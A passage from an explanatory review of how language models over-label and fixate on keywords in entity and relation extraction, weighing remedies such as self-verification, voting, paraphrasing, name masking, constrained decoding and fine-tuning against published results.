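Training on corrections helped a little even when the model didn't use them during testing. Running the correction step added another 0.1 to 1.1 points. With perfect error detection, scores were about 9 to 10 points higher still, so the main obstacle is finding the errors. Some of that difference comes from deleting every answer that matches nothing in the gold annotation.

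The trained models were good at confirming correct answers but poor at diagnosing wrong ones. Qwen2.5 1.5B had an F1 of 92.8% for recognising correct answers, 59.1% for answers that overlapped with no real name (the category closest to over-labelling), and 27.7% for spans that were too long. On WNUT 2017, where error detection was weakest, the correction step lowered F1 for all four models.

On a sample from OntoNotes 5.0, repeating the correction raised F1 by up to 1.9 points after three rounds, and F1 levelled off after four. The first round caused the largest drop in recall, up to 2.5 points, and later rounds recovered a little of it.

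### The cost of extra calls

The yes-or-no check needs a separate call to the model for every proposed name. Shlyk and colleagues estimate the number of checking calls for a passage with *n* proposed names:

- GPT-NER: *n*
- VerifiNER: from 2*n* to 2*αn* + 2*n*, where *α* controls how many alternative spans it considers
- FETA: 1

With 10 names and *α* = 2, GPT-NER needs 10 calls, VerifiNER 20 to 60, and FETA 1. The difference in price may be smaller, because a yes-or-no answer is a single word, whereas FETA's second call rewrites the whole passage. Over-labelling also makes it more expensive to check names one by one, since every false name needs its own call. Kim and colleagues spent $470 on GPT-3.5 for their study, even though they limited costs by sampling only 500 documents from one dataset and 100 from the other.

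Another way to save money is to use the language model only for difficult texts. In the Nepali study, Wang had a small encoder model label all 2,299 test tweets and passed a tweet to Gemma only if the encoder's probability for any of its labels was below 90%. This selected 214 tweets, or 9%. Using Gemma's answers for those tweets raised overall F1 from 80.8% to 81.8%, without self-verification.

That gain is uncertain. Gemma's F1 on the difficult tweets averaged 67.7% in the runs used for the combined score but 65.0% in another set of runs with the same prompts, and Wang could not explain the difference. The encoder averaged 63.2% on those tweets.

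## Do rewording, voting and hiding names weaken the pull of keywords?

Self-verification targets false positives. For keyword overfocus, Sun and colleagues proposed rewording the text in their 2023 study of ChatGPT, on the theory that a misleading word will be missing from most of the new versions. Their paraphrase method has three steps:

1. ChatGPT rewrites the text several times, keeping the meaning but changing the wording.
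2. ChatGPT labels each version in a separate prompt.
3. A program counts the labels, and the most common one wins.

The method works only when a whole text gets one label, as in sentiment analysis. In NER, the answer has to be a span of the original text. If a paraphrase turns "Blair arrived in Washington" into "The prime minister landed in the US capital", the model can mark "the US capital" as a location, but a program can't reliably match those words to "Washington".

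This technique raised accuracy only slightly, from 96.5% to 96.7% on CommitmentBank, a natural language inference dataset, and from 98.2% to 98.4% on Yelp, a set of reviews. That is one more correct answer in every 500 texts. Few errors remained before the researchers added it, but it removed only about 6% of them on CommitmentBank and 11% on Yelp.

These gains also don't show that the method reduces keyword overfocus, because the researchers used ordinary test texts, not ones in which a prominent word suggests the wrong label. The method includes a vote, which can raise accuracy without any rewording, so a fairer test would compare the method with a vote over repeated answers to the original text. The "news agency" example comes from question answering, but the results for that task don't include paraphrasing.

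Rewording may also leave the keyword in place or replace it with a similar one. "The news agency reports that the government" could easily become "According to the news agency, the government". In "I expected something terrible and loved every minute", "terrible" could become "awful", which is equally negative. A paraphrase can also change the right label, for instance by turning a sarcastic review into sincere praise. The 2023 method doesn't check for either problem, unlike the edits that Ravuru and Srivastava used to test for shortcuts.

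### What a vote can correct

Suppose a model labels five versions of a text, and each answer has an independent probability *p* of being right. With two possible labels, the majority is right with probability:

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

If a model answers five times, each answer is independently right 70% of the time, and the majority answer wins, voting raises accuracy from 70% to 84%. If the five answers are always right or wrong together, accuracy stays at 70%. Voting favors the answer the model already tends to give, so it lowers accuracy when that answer is wrong. For example, if each independent answer is right only 30% of the time, perhaps because a keyword usually misleads the model on that text, the vote is right only 16% of the time.

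An average accuracy of 70% can therefore lead to quite different results:

| How often the model labels each of 100 texts correctly | Accuracy with five votes | Accuracy with very many votes |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time for every text | 84% | 100% |
| 80% of the time for 80 texts, 30% for the other 20 | 79% | 80% |
| Always for 70 texts, never for the other 30 | 70% | 70% |

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that as more answers from one model are added to a vote, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of items on which the model's most common answer is right. In open-ended problems, the right answer can win with less than half the votes if the wrong answers are all different. That is less likely with keyword overfocus, because the keyword tends to produce the same wrong label each time. Paraphrasing a text that contains such a keyword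 can help only if the new wording makes the right label more likely.

Another way to describe the problem is to calculate how many independent votes a set of *N* answers is worth. If *ρ* is the average correlation between errors, the formula is:

effective votes = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

In an example from *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth only 2.6 independent votes. An unlimited number would be worth no more than 3.3. The study gave each attempt a different reasoning strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, to make errors less similar, but this did not solve the problem.

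### Do different prompts and models make different mistakes?

Rewording should help more when a model's errors depend on the exact prompt. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) measured this dependence with multiple-choice questions. They called a question prompt-sensitive if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt produced the same answer less than 80% of the time.

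In one example, the model must choose a drug for a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B gave different answers when the researchers changed the order of the options. The version trained to follow instructions chose tetracycline every time, although that drug has known risks in pregnancy. A vote might correct the first model but not the second. Choosing tetracycline looks like keyword overfocus, since drugs of this kind are a common treatment for Lyme disease in adults who aren't pregnant. However, the researchers didn't test whether the name of the disease caused the error.

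The mix of stable errors and errors that changed with the prompt varied by dataset. For three open models from 2022 and 2023, changing the prompt altered the answers to 50% to 56% of the questions in Med-HALT, a medical test, but only 18% to 23% of those in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Most errors on TruthfulQA were therefore stable. Even on Med-HALT, the models were right only 28% to 29% of the time, so the right answer may rarely have been the most common one.

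Asking several different models has a similar limit. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if the models are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Part of the shortfall may be due to weaker models outvoting better ones.

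A vote can make answers more stable without making them more accurate. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a majority vote stays the same under small changes to the input if most of the models keep giving the same answer, though that answer can be wrong. The paper notes that models trained on overlapping data share biases, so their errors cannot be fully independent.

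### Listing the keywords, then reasoning

Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Text Classification via Large Language Models*, took the opposite approach to paraphrasing by asking the model to list clues such as keywords and tone, reason about how they fit together, and then choose a label. They call this clue-and-reasoning prompting. For a review that calls a screenplay "so clever you want to hate it", the clues include "clever" and "want to hate it". The model identifies the second phrase as a paradox and labels the review "positive" despite the word "hate".

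The researchers tested GPT-3 (davinci-003) on five datasets of film reviews and news. The table gives average accuracy.

| Demonstrations | Label only | Step-by-step reasoning | Clues, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 90.9% | 91.8% |
| 16 chosen at random | 91.3% | 92.8% | 95.0% |
| 16 chosen with a fine-tuned encoder | 94.1% | 94.4% | 96.0% |

A vote over several runs, weighted by the model's probabilities, raised the best score to 96.4%. A fine-tuned RoBERTa averaged 95.4%.

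The method clearly improved accuracy, but it may have done so by helping GPT-3 use keywords rather than resist them. Removing the clues from the demonstrations lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on film reviews and 3.0 on R8, a news dataset. Removing the reasoning lowered it less, by 1.1 and 0.5 points. In news, words such as "acquisition" usually indicate the right topic, so listing them should help. None of the five datasets consists of texts whose keywords point to the wrong label.

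One of the paper's examples could be a case of keyword overfocus. GPT-3 had to label the input "press the delete key" as either "positive" or "negative". With a direct prompt, it answered "neutral", which was not a permitted label. With the new method, it listed "delete key" as a clue, reasoned that deleting means removing something, and answered "negative". That label is sensible if the input is a critic's verdict on a film. But if it is a computer instruction, it has no sentiment, and the method has produced a label from a single phrase.

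Newer models gain less consistently from reasoning. In *TextReasoningBench*, Guo, Zhang and Qin (2026) tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Max between December 2025 and February 2026. Their tests of irony and sarcasm are the most relevant here, because the literal words often suggest the wrong label. The table shows the change in F1 compared with asking directly for a label, in percentage points, averaged across the five models.

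| Method | News topics | Film reviews | Irony | Sarcasm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line of reasoning | +0.8 | −0.2 | −0.4 | +1.3 |
| Several lines of reasoning and a vote | +1.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| Separate cues, each with a tentative label | +0.6 | +0.1 | −0.6 | +1.0 |
| Much longer reasoning | +1.4 | +0.3 | +2.4 | +5.1 |

The third method is the closest to listing clues, and its effect on irony ranged from a loss of 7.0 points for Gemini to a gain of 3.9 for Kimi. Longer reasoning helped most on average, but Gemini and Qwen did slightly worse with it on both irony and sarcasm. Many of the strategies used 10 to 100 times as many tokens as a direct answer.

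Reasoning models can have their own shortcuts. *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) inserted phrases such as "wait, let me think" into questions where the second option was always wrong. The phrases lowered accuracy, and models trained to reason were on average about 10% less robust to them than standard models.

### Masking names and subtracting their effect

Methods aimed at entity bias can be more precise than general paraphrasing because the names to change are already known. The simplest is masking, which replaces each name with a neutral marker. This stops the model from using the name as a shortcut, but it also removes any useful evidence in the name. In tests by Wang, Mo and colleagues, masking closed the gap between original sentences and sentences with swapped names, but only by lowering RoBERTa's F1 on the original TACRED test from 71.1% to 61.4%. On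 the sentences with swapped names, F1 was 61.9% with masking and 62.3% without it.

CoRE, from Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Should We Rely on Entity Mentions for Relation Extraction?*, keeps the names but subtracts their separate effect. It runs a trained model three times: on the full sentence, on the names with all other words hidden, and on an input with everything hidden. Each run gives every possible relation a score, and CoRE combines them:

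final score = full score − λ₁ × names-only score − λ₂ × empty-input score

The third run measures the model's general preference for common labels. The researchers choose the weights λ₁ and λ₂ once, on a separate set of examples.

In one TACRED sentence, farmhands demand that a woman named Bibi convert to Islam. An encoder model labelled Islam as her religion, and did the same when given only the two names. Suppose the full sentence scores 4.0 for "religion" and 3.5 for "no relation", while the names alone score 2.0 and 0.5. With λ₁ at 0.5 and λ₂ at zero, subtracting half of each names-only score leaves 3.0 for "religion" and 3.25 for "no relation", which makes "no relation" the higher score. CoRE did correct the model's real answer, so reducing keyword overfocus can also prevent over-labelling.

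On TACRED, CoRE raised LUKE's F1, averaged with equal weight for each relation, from 58.8% to 61.7%. The gain was much larger, from 51.9% to 69.3%, on examples where the names alone suggested the wrong relation. But that test strongly favours CoRE because it leaves out every example where the names suggested the right relation, and subtraction is most likely to harm those.

CoRE did not help with swapped names in the tests by Wang, Mo and colleagues. RoBERTa's F1 on those names fell from 62.3% to 61.2%, while its score on the original names rose by 0.2 points. They suggest this is because CoRE suits tests that give every relation equal weight, and because they chose its settings on examples with the original names, so the settings may not work on new ones.

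### Replacing a name with similar names

The in-context intervention, also by Wang, Mo and colleagues, needs only a prompt, so it works with models whose internal scores are not available. For the sentence about Bill Gates visiting Microsoft, it has four steps:

1. Replace each name with a placeholder.
2. Ask the model for two similar names, such as Steve Jobs and Jeff Bezos.
3. Define the placeholder as any of the three people, and do the same for the company.
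4. Put the definitions before the altered sentence and ask for the relation.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 (davinci-003, the same model that other studies call GPT-3) on sentences from a revised version of TACRED. Another team had built this test set by putting each pair of names into a sentence that stated a different relation. Wang, Mo and colleagues measured how often the model kept the old answer:

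memorisation ratio = old answers / (old answers + correctly updated answers)

Without detailed task instructions, the intervention lowered this ratio by 17.6 points compared with the best alternative prompt. The alternatives included adding "in the given context" to the question, and attributing the text to someone called Bob and asking for Bob's opinion.

Leaving out the definition lowered the ratio to zero but also caused the sharp drop in F1 described earlier. Listing the original person and company in the same position in both lists made the ratio rise again, apparently because the model could match Gates to Microsoft.

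This is good evidence that similar names can weaken an association in GPT-3.5. But the names in the test always came from a different relation, so the test doesn't show how much accuracy the method loses when a name is helpful. The researchers also removed every "no relation" example, so the results don't measure over-labelling.

For encoder models, the same team replaced names inside the network. An encoder represents each piece of a name as a list of numbers, and similar names have similar lists. The method replaces each list with a random point among its three nearest neighbours during training, and with the centre of that group during testing. This keeps what the neighbours share, such as being technology founders, but loses some of what is specific to Bill Gates.

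Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, add random variation to names instead. Their network learns an average and a spread for each name, draws a random list of numbers *z* from that range, and mixes it equally with the original list *x*:

new representation = 0.5*x* + 0.5*z*

The other words enter the network unchanged. During training, a penalty limits how much information *z* can carry about a particular name, while the usual objective rewards the network for keeping what it needs to identify the relation.

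The researchers compared these methods on TACRED and on BioRED, a biomedical dataset, using both the original names and replacements of the same type. The table gives RoBERTa's F1 scores.

| Method | TACRED, original | TACRED, replaced | BioRED, original | BioRED, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 70.8% | 61.5% | 57.7% | 47.9% |
| Masking | 62.0% | 60.6% | 55.2% | 45.7% |
| Random names during training | 67.1% | 61.2% | 56.9% | 46.8% |
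| Nearest neighbours | 70.5% | 67.5% | 57.3% | 52.5% |
| Variational method | 70.7% | 67.2% | 63.0% | 52.5% |

The last two methods removed roughly two thirds of the gap in scores between original and replaced names on TACRED, with almost no loss on the original names. They did about equally well, except that the variational method also improved the score on BioRED's original names. On financial filings, where replacing the names had lowered RoBERTa's score by only 2.4 points, the variational method recovered 1.7 of them.

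Training with random names gave less consistent results. It didn't help RoBERTa on replaced names here, but it raised RoBERTa's F1 from 62.3% to 65.8% in the tests by Wang, Mo and colleagues.

The two best methods both change the network's internal representation of a name, so neither can be applied through a prompt. Mensah and colleagues write that their method doesn't easily extend to large language models. Switching off attention heads, as Eshuijs and colleagues did with GPT-2, also requires access to the network.

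Even when a model handles names better, it must still understand the sentence. Mensah and colleagues looked at the tenth of the financial examples with the widest learned spread, where the model should depend most on context. F1 on these examples was 71.9% with the original names, compared with 75.7% overall, but only 54.6% with replaced names, compared with 74.0% overall. The researchers conclude that the surrounding words did not always give the model a strong enough signal to identify the relation.

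## Does restricting what the model may write stop it inventing?

A developer can restrict in advance what a model writes. Such limits can guarantee that an answer has the right form, such as valid JSON, and that its labels come from a permitted list or its spans from the source text. The answer may still be false for that text. For the headline "Rare Hendrix song sells for $17", the answer `{"location": "Hendrix"}` is valid JSON, uses a permitted label and copies a word from the headline, but it wrongly labels Hendrix as a location.

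### How constrained decoding works

The usual way to enforce a form or a list is constrained decoding, which Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, set out mathematically. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Before the model picks one, a separate program does three things:

1. It works out which tokens could continue a valid answer, using a grammar (a set of rules that describes the permitted outputs).
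2. It sets the probability of every other token to zero.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, *Z*, so that they add up to one again.

Suppose the permitted relations are "kill", "live in" and "work for", and the sentence is about Charles Guiteau shooting President Garfield. The model gives "shot" a probability of 60% as the first word of the label, "kill" 30% and "live" 10%. No permitted relation begins with "shot", so the constraint sets its probability to zero, and "kill" rises to 30/40, or 75%. The constraint has replaced an unlisted label with the correct one.

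Nguyen and colleagues prove that, with the same prompt and the same reasoning, a constraint can't make the right answer less likely if the grammar permits that answer. For a right answer of *n* tokens:

probability with constraint = probability without constraint / (*Z*₁ × *Z*₂ × ... × *Z*ₙ)

Each *Z* is at most one, so the probability stays the same or rises.

The proof doesn't apply to a null instance if the list doesn't include "none". Suppose a sentence mentions two unconnected people, and the model gives "none" a probability of 90%, "work" 6% and "live" 4%. If the grammar excludes "none", *Z* is 0.10 and "work" rises to 60%, so the output is a relation to which the model originally gave a very low probability.

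Constrained decoding also checks only one token ahead, a weakness that Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) describe in *The Format Tax*. If the list contains "place of birth" and "place of death", a model that starts to write "place of residence" can get as far as "place of" and must then finish with "birth" or "death".

### Effects on accuracy

In tests on open models released between 2024 and 2026, Nguyen and colleagues found that models were as accurate or more accurate with constraints than without them when the prompt and format stayed the same. For example, on a puzzle that involved joining the last letters of names, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 86.8% to 89.9% with constraints.

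Asking for a format can itself lower accuracy. Lee and colleagues tested six open models on maths, science and logic problems. Requesting a format such as JSON in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Some newer closed models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, were no less accurate when they wrote JSON. Letting a model answer freely and then convert its answer separately recovered most of the loss.

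*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a different pattern, in which enforcing the format lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by 25.3 points but Qwen3-8B's by only 1.2. Asking for JSON had a smaller effect. The effect on one model is therefore weak evidence of the effect on another.

Extraction depends less on long reasoning, so its results may differ. *Lot Machine* (2026), a study of auction catalogues, found that enforcing the output format slightly improved accuracy for most models. Without enforcement, the small, locally run models never produced valid JSON.

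The February *ExtractBench* had less encouraging results. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, filled in forms with information from 35 PDF documents. The researchers first described the form in the prompt, then used each provider's own system for enforcing it, which is meant to guarantee valid output. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37% with enforcement, mainly because the providers' systems rejected some complicated forms outright. All of them rejected the résumé form, which had produced 26 valid outputs in 42 attempts without enforcement.

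The researchers also suggest that enforcement makes models read less accurately, citing GPT-5's drop from 86.9% to 70.0% on credit agreements, but GPT-5.2 rose from 6.2% to 51.0% on research papers. The tables imply that, excluding résumés, the six models got 604 fields right without enforcement and about 608 with it. Almost all of the overall loss therefore came from the rejected résumé form.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, concludes that constraints help when they remove formatting errors, but do harm when they turn a visible failure into a wrong answer in a valid format. Malformed JSON stops the software that reads it, so someone is likely to notice, but the software keeps running when a label is permitted but false.

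### Required fields and minimum counts

Most of Usman's models invented a public reaction in the form with required fields, but they could have refused to fill in the form. Usman therefore repeated the test on five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and used constrained decoding to make refusal impossible. These models invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of forms.

Adding "insufficient evidence" to the permitted answers didn't help, and the rate of invention was 100% for all five models. In about 200 forms, the models never chose this option or left the field blank for the public's sentiment, the themes or the representative reaction. They chose it 12 times for the level of controversy, a less important field. Constrained decoding can't make a model choose "none" just by permitting it.

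The placeholder for a missing value also matters. The prompt in *SO-Bench* tells models to write "#" in text fields that have no value, which software can recognise as missing. This is safer than its rule for fixed lists, which produces a label that looks like any other.

A form can also force a model to invent entries by requiring a minimum number of them. In an example from *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026), an email contained one request, but the form required at least three. Qwen3.5-9B returned the request, a sentence of background and "Thanks, Alan".

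The experiment included eight open models and 558 documents. The middle column covers documents with fewer true items than the minimum of three or five. The last column covers documents with no true items and a minimum of one, so it measures over-labelling directly.

| Form | Lists with too many items | Empty documents given an item |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 34.5% | 34.9% |
| Minimum stated | 55.4% | 42.3% |
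| Minimum stated, with a line allowing fewer | 31.0% | 31.8% |
| Minimum enforced | 90.1% | 82.4% |
| Minimum enforced, "N/A" allowed | 51.0% | 30.0% |

"N/A" helped much more here than "insufficient evidence" did in Usman's test, although the two smallest models rarely used it. The line allowing fewer items also led the models to miss more of the true items, 24.3% compared with 17.0% without a minimum.

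When a model returns a list that is too short, some software sends it back with an error message. When Barali and Paudel did this with Qwen3.5-9B, the share of these lists with too many items rose from 10.0% to 69.0%. Minimums of three or five are rare in practice, but 7.7% of the forms in a collection of 9,542 real ones required at least one entry in a list.

### Matching spans to the source

A program can search the source for each span and reject any it can't find. This check would remove "Milan" from the answer for a sentence that mentions only "Inter". It would also reject "Jocelyn Angloma" if the source misspells the name, unless the program allows near matches.

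Checking that extracted text appears in the source misses many false positives, because models often copy real text that doesn't answer the question. "Thanks, Alan" would pass, for example. Barali and Paudel found that when the form stated a minimum number of entries, about 47% of the extra entries passed a source check.

In long documents, the check may catch almost nothing. Qian (2026), in *From Unreliable to Usable*, asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash to extract attackers, software vulnerabilities and attack techniques from reports on cyberattacks. On the test reports, recall was 81% to 98%, but precision was only 6% to 34%. The stronger GPT-6.1-Sol also had low precision, about 6% on vulnerabilities.

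Two other language models then classified 360 of the answers. After weighting the sample to represent the full output, Qian estimates that 65.6% were background mentions, such as a vulnerability that the report discusses but was not involved in the attack. Another 19.9% were relevant to the attack but missing from the gold annotation, which lists only the main items. The text did not support 1.2%. Qian describes these as shares of the false positives, but the table also includes answers that match the gold annotation. Excluding those matches, background mentions make up about 75% of the false positives.

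Qian also inserted a sentence about a made-up vulnerability and stated that it was unrelated to the attack. In up to 26.7% of 45 tests, the model still linked the vulnerability to the attack. That answer would pass a source check because the name is in the text. The error resembles keyword overfocus, since the name influences the model more than the statement that it is irrelevant.

Requiring a supporting quotation is a stricter check, but it would reject many answers. Under a strict matching rule, the three models' evidence appeared in the relevant part of the report for only 24% to 40% of answers. One reason is that the models used standard names for attack techniques that the reports described in ordinary language.

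### Choosing medical codes from five candidates

SNOMED CT is a catalogue of medical concepts, each with a numeric code. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, researchers tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a dataset of 272 hospital discharge summaries, with 68 reserved for testing. The models assigned codes in four ways:

- By position: the model gave each term's character positions and wrote its code from memory.
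- By mention: the model copied each term, stated which occurrence it was and wrote the code from memory.
- With correct spans: the prompt supplied the terms from the gold annotation, and the model wrote only the codes.
- From five candidates: the model listed the terms, a program found the five catalogue entries with the most similar names, and the model chose one of them or wrote "000000000" if none fitted.

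The table gives the share of all outputs that contain a non-existent code, the F1 score, and an overlap score explained below. The study reports no F1 for the runs with correct spans.

| Method | Model | Non-existent codes | F1 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By position | GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 16.3% | 0.2% |
| By position | Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| By position | Sonnet 4.5 | 18.8% | 1.8% | 1.6% |
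| By mention | GPT-5.2 | 13.6% | 55.4% | 5.4% |
| By mention | Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 61.2% | 9.0% |
| By mention | Sonnet 4.5 | 17.8% | 44.1% | 4.8% |
| With correct spans | GPT-5.2 | 14.3% | – | 6.7% |
| With correct spans | Opus 4.6 | 13.6% | – | 12.4% |
| With correct spans | Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | – | 8.0% |
| From five candidates | GPT-5.2 | 0% | 18.7% | 11.7% |
| From five candidates | Opus 4.6 | 0.003% | 22.6% | 14.6% |
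| From five candidates | Sonnet 4.5 | 0.003% | 22.1% | 14.1% |

When the models wrote codes from memory, about 11% to 19% of all outputs were codes that do not exist. Among distinct codes, the share was 19% to 55%. The range of 18% to 54% for invalid codes, given earlier with check digits, is also a share of distinct codes.

The models almost stopped inventing codes when they were told to choose from five candidates. GPT-5.2 invented none, and the two Claude models invented one each. Only the prompt limited the choice, so constrained decoding could have prevented those two as well.

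But F1 was only 19% to 23% with this method, compared with 44% to 61% for writing codes by mention. GPT-5.2's precision fell from 72% to 16%, so most of its answers were wrong even though every code was real. The list of candidates may be part of the reason, because if the right code isn't among the five, the model can only decline or choose a wrong one. The right code seems likely to be missing for abbreviations such as "MCV", which look nothing like the full name of the blood test.

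However, the F1 scores may not be comparable. GPT-5.2's recall was 45% when it worked by mention, but when it was given all the correct spans, it chose the right code for only 30% of them. It is unlikely to have coded more terms correctly with less help, so the F1 for work by mention may count terms as correct when the model found them but gave them the wrong code.

The overlap score does require the right code. For each concept, it is:

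overlap = characters that both the model and the gold annotation assign to the concept / characters that either assigns to it

The study averages this over all concepts, so rare ones count as much as common ones. By this measure, choosing from five candidates was the best method for every model, though all the scores were low. The study is therefore strong evidence that a short list prevents non-existent codes, but it doesn't settle whether the list makes coding more or less accurate.

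Each model invented slightly more codes when given the correct spans than when it worked by mention. Every supplied term had a code in the gold annotation, so failure to find the right terms can't explain the inventions. The prompt required a code for every term and offered no way to decline, which may have encouraged guessing. But the prompt for work by position let the models decline by answering "000000000", and they still invented 12% to 19% of codes.

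The researchers work for Emtelligent, which sells a rival system. That system had an F1 score of 89.9%, but the researchers had used the company's software to re-annotate the dataset, which they acknowledge favours their product. KIRI, an open system that never invents codes because it looks them up in a dictionary, scored 77.6% after training on the new annotations. The re-annotation affects F1 and overlap, but not the count of non-existent codes. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may invent fewer codes.

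### Letting a small model choose the candidates

A fine-tuned encoder can also produce the short list. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model Is Not a Good Few-shot Information Extractor*, call their version filter-then-rerank:

1. A small model gives each possible label a probability.
2. If the highest probability is above a threshold, the small model's answer stands.
3. Otherwise, the language model answers a multiple-choice question that offers the three likeliest labels and "none".

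They designed the method after comparing large and small models on nine datasets. The table shows some results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and the best small model. Both had 20 training examples per label, or 100 for TACREV, a corrected version of TACRED, though GPT-4 could use only those that fitted in its prompt.

| Dataset | Labels | GPT-4 F1 | Small model F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003 (names) | 4 | 84.7% | 72.3% |
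| OntoNotes (names) | 18 | 65.6% | 74.9% |
| FewNERD (names) | 66 | 57.8% | 61.4% |
| TACREV (relations) | 41 | 59.3% | 72.6% |
| MAVEN (events) | 168 | 30.2% | 54.7% |

GPT-4 did better only on the dataset with four labels. But when Ma and colleagues grouped cases by the small model's confidence, they found that language models improved the answers to the hard cases and made the easy ones worse. Most easy cases were null instances. In FewNERD, the easy cases had 9.4 null instances for every name, while the hard ones had 1.3.

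The language models over-labelled these easy cases even though "none" was one of the choices. One model labelled "died" as a person in a sentence about a Roman soldier who "died 5th century AD", and labelled "of" as an organisation in another sentence.

When GPT-3 (davinci-003) answered only the hard cases, F1 rose by an average of 2.4 points over the small model alone. The language models handled about 0.5% to 10% of cases, which cut cost and time by 80% to 90% compared with using GPT-3 for everything.

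Another test with GPT-4 shows how much the results depend on keeping easy cases away from the language model. In the two middle columns, GPT-4 received a plain question with every label as an option and no demonstrations. The last column adds demonstrations, written-out reasoning and the short list of labels.

| Dataset | Small models alone | GPT-4 on every case | GPT-4 on hard cases | Full method |
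|---|---|---|---|---|
| FewNERD | 62.6% | 12.5% | 62.4% | 63.6% |
| TACREV | 74.1% | 59.9% | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| ACE05 (events) | 66.5% | 5.4% | 66.5% | 67.8% |

Sending every case to GPT-4 gave very poor results on FewNERD and ACE05. Even on the hard cases, GPT-4 did not improve overall results until it had the extra help, and the short list accounted for only part of the gain. These results are for 2023 models, but Wang's 2026 study of Nepali tweets found a similar benefit when Gemma 4 26B labelled only the tweets on which an encoder was unsure.

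The method relies on the small model giving low confidence to its wrong answers. If a familiar name leads an encoder to give a false relation high confidence, the method treats the case as easy and never passes it to the language model.

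## Does training on the task remove the two failures?

Unlike most of the remedies described so far, fine-tuning changes the language model's parameters. This makes it the most direct test of the 2023 claim that hallucination and keyword overfocus are "intrinsic pitfalls". If a model stops making these errors after training on labelled examples, the errors can't be an unavoidable result of writing answers as text.

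### Named entities

In their comparison of output formats, Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned their eight models, which had 3 to 9 billion parameters, with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a smaller set of added ones. Two of the four datasets contain nested names, such as "Washington" inside "University of Washington". The table gives the average F1 for each of the five formats.

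| Output format | Datasets without nested names | Datasets with nested names |
|---|---|---|
| Inline brackets | 91.91% | 82.85% |
| Inline tags | 91.71% | 82.67% |
| JSON, with the number of each occurrence | 91.17% | 80.07% |
| JSON, grouped by type | 90.78% | 81.69% |
| JSON with character offsets | 53.91% | 34.53% |

The low scores for offsets come almost entirely from counting errors. Ignoring the offsets and checking only each name's text and type raised average F1 on CoNLL 2003 from 61.6% to 92.4%. Most of the wrong offsets were within three characters of the right position.

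The next table compares the best trained language model on each dataset with the best encoder-based system.

| Dataset | Language model F1 | Encoder F1 |
|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003 (news) | 93.85% | 93.64% |
| OntoNotes 5.0 (general) | 91.28% | 92.07% |
| ACE2005 (general, nested names) | 88.02% | 90.00% |
| GENIA (biomedical, nested names) | 79.73% | 83.75% |

Zhan and colleagues attribute the gap on biomedical text to a lack of specialist knowledge. The instructions may also have contributed, because GENIA's official annotation guidelines were unavailable and a language model wrote the label definitions instead.

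Over-labelling persisted after training. The researchers sorted the remaining errors on CoNLL 2003 for LLaMA 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, and for BERT-MRC, an encoder-based system.

| Error | Share of LLaMA's errors | Share of BERT-MRC's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Span or type that does not exist | 0% | 0% |
| Marked text that overlaps no gold name | 25.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong type | 38.2% | 29.0% |
| Omitted name | 13.7% | 45.5% |

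These are shares of each model's errors, not hallucination rates. BERT-MRC omitted so many names that its other errors make up a smaller share. The F1 scores give a rough estimate of how often each error occurred, if each type or boundary mistake counts as one false positive and one false negative. For every 1,000 gold names, LLaMA marked about 19 spans that overlapped no name and missed about 10 names, while BERT-MRC marked about 11 such spans and missed more than 40 names.

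By this estimate, about 2% of the spans that the trained LLaMA marked were not names, though some of these are disputable, such as "Super 12". The figure for GPT-3.5 with one demonstration, on other sentences from the same dataset, was 29%. The models differ, so training may not explain the whole difference. But Zhan and colleagues also found that their eight models scored far lower with five demonstrations and no training than after training.

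### Replacing the labels with symbols

A fine-tuned model could score well by memorizing which names are people and which are places, without using the rest of the sentence. To test this, Zhan and colleagues replaced the labels with the letters A to D in the training and test data, so that "Havel" was labeled B instead of person. They expected the change to lower the scores of models that relied on memorized links between names and labels.

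Average F1 on CoNLL 2003 fell by 0.17 points when the prompt explained the letters and rose by 0.01 when it didn't. The results were similar on a corrected version of the dataset that was unlikely to have been in the models' original training data. The researchers conclude that the models recognise entities and do not rely on memorised labels.

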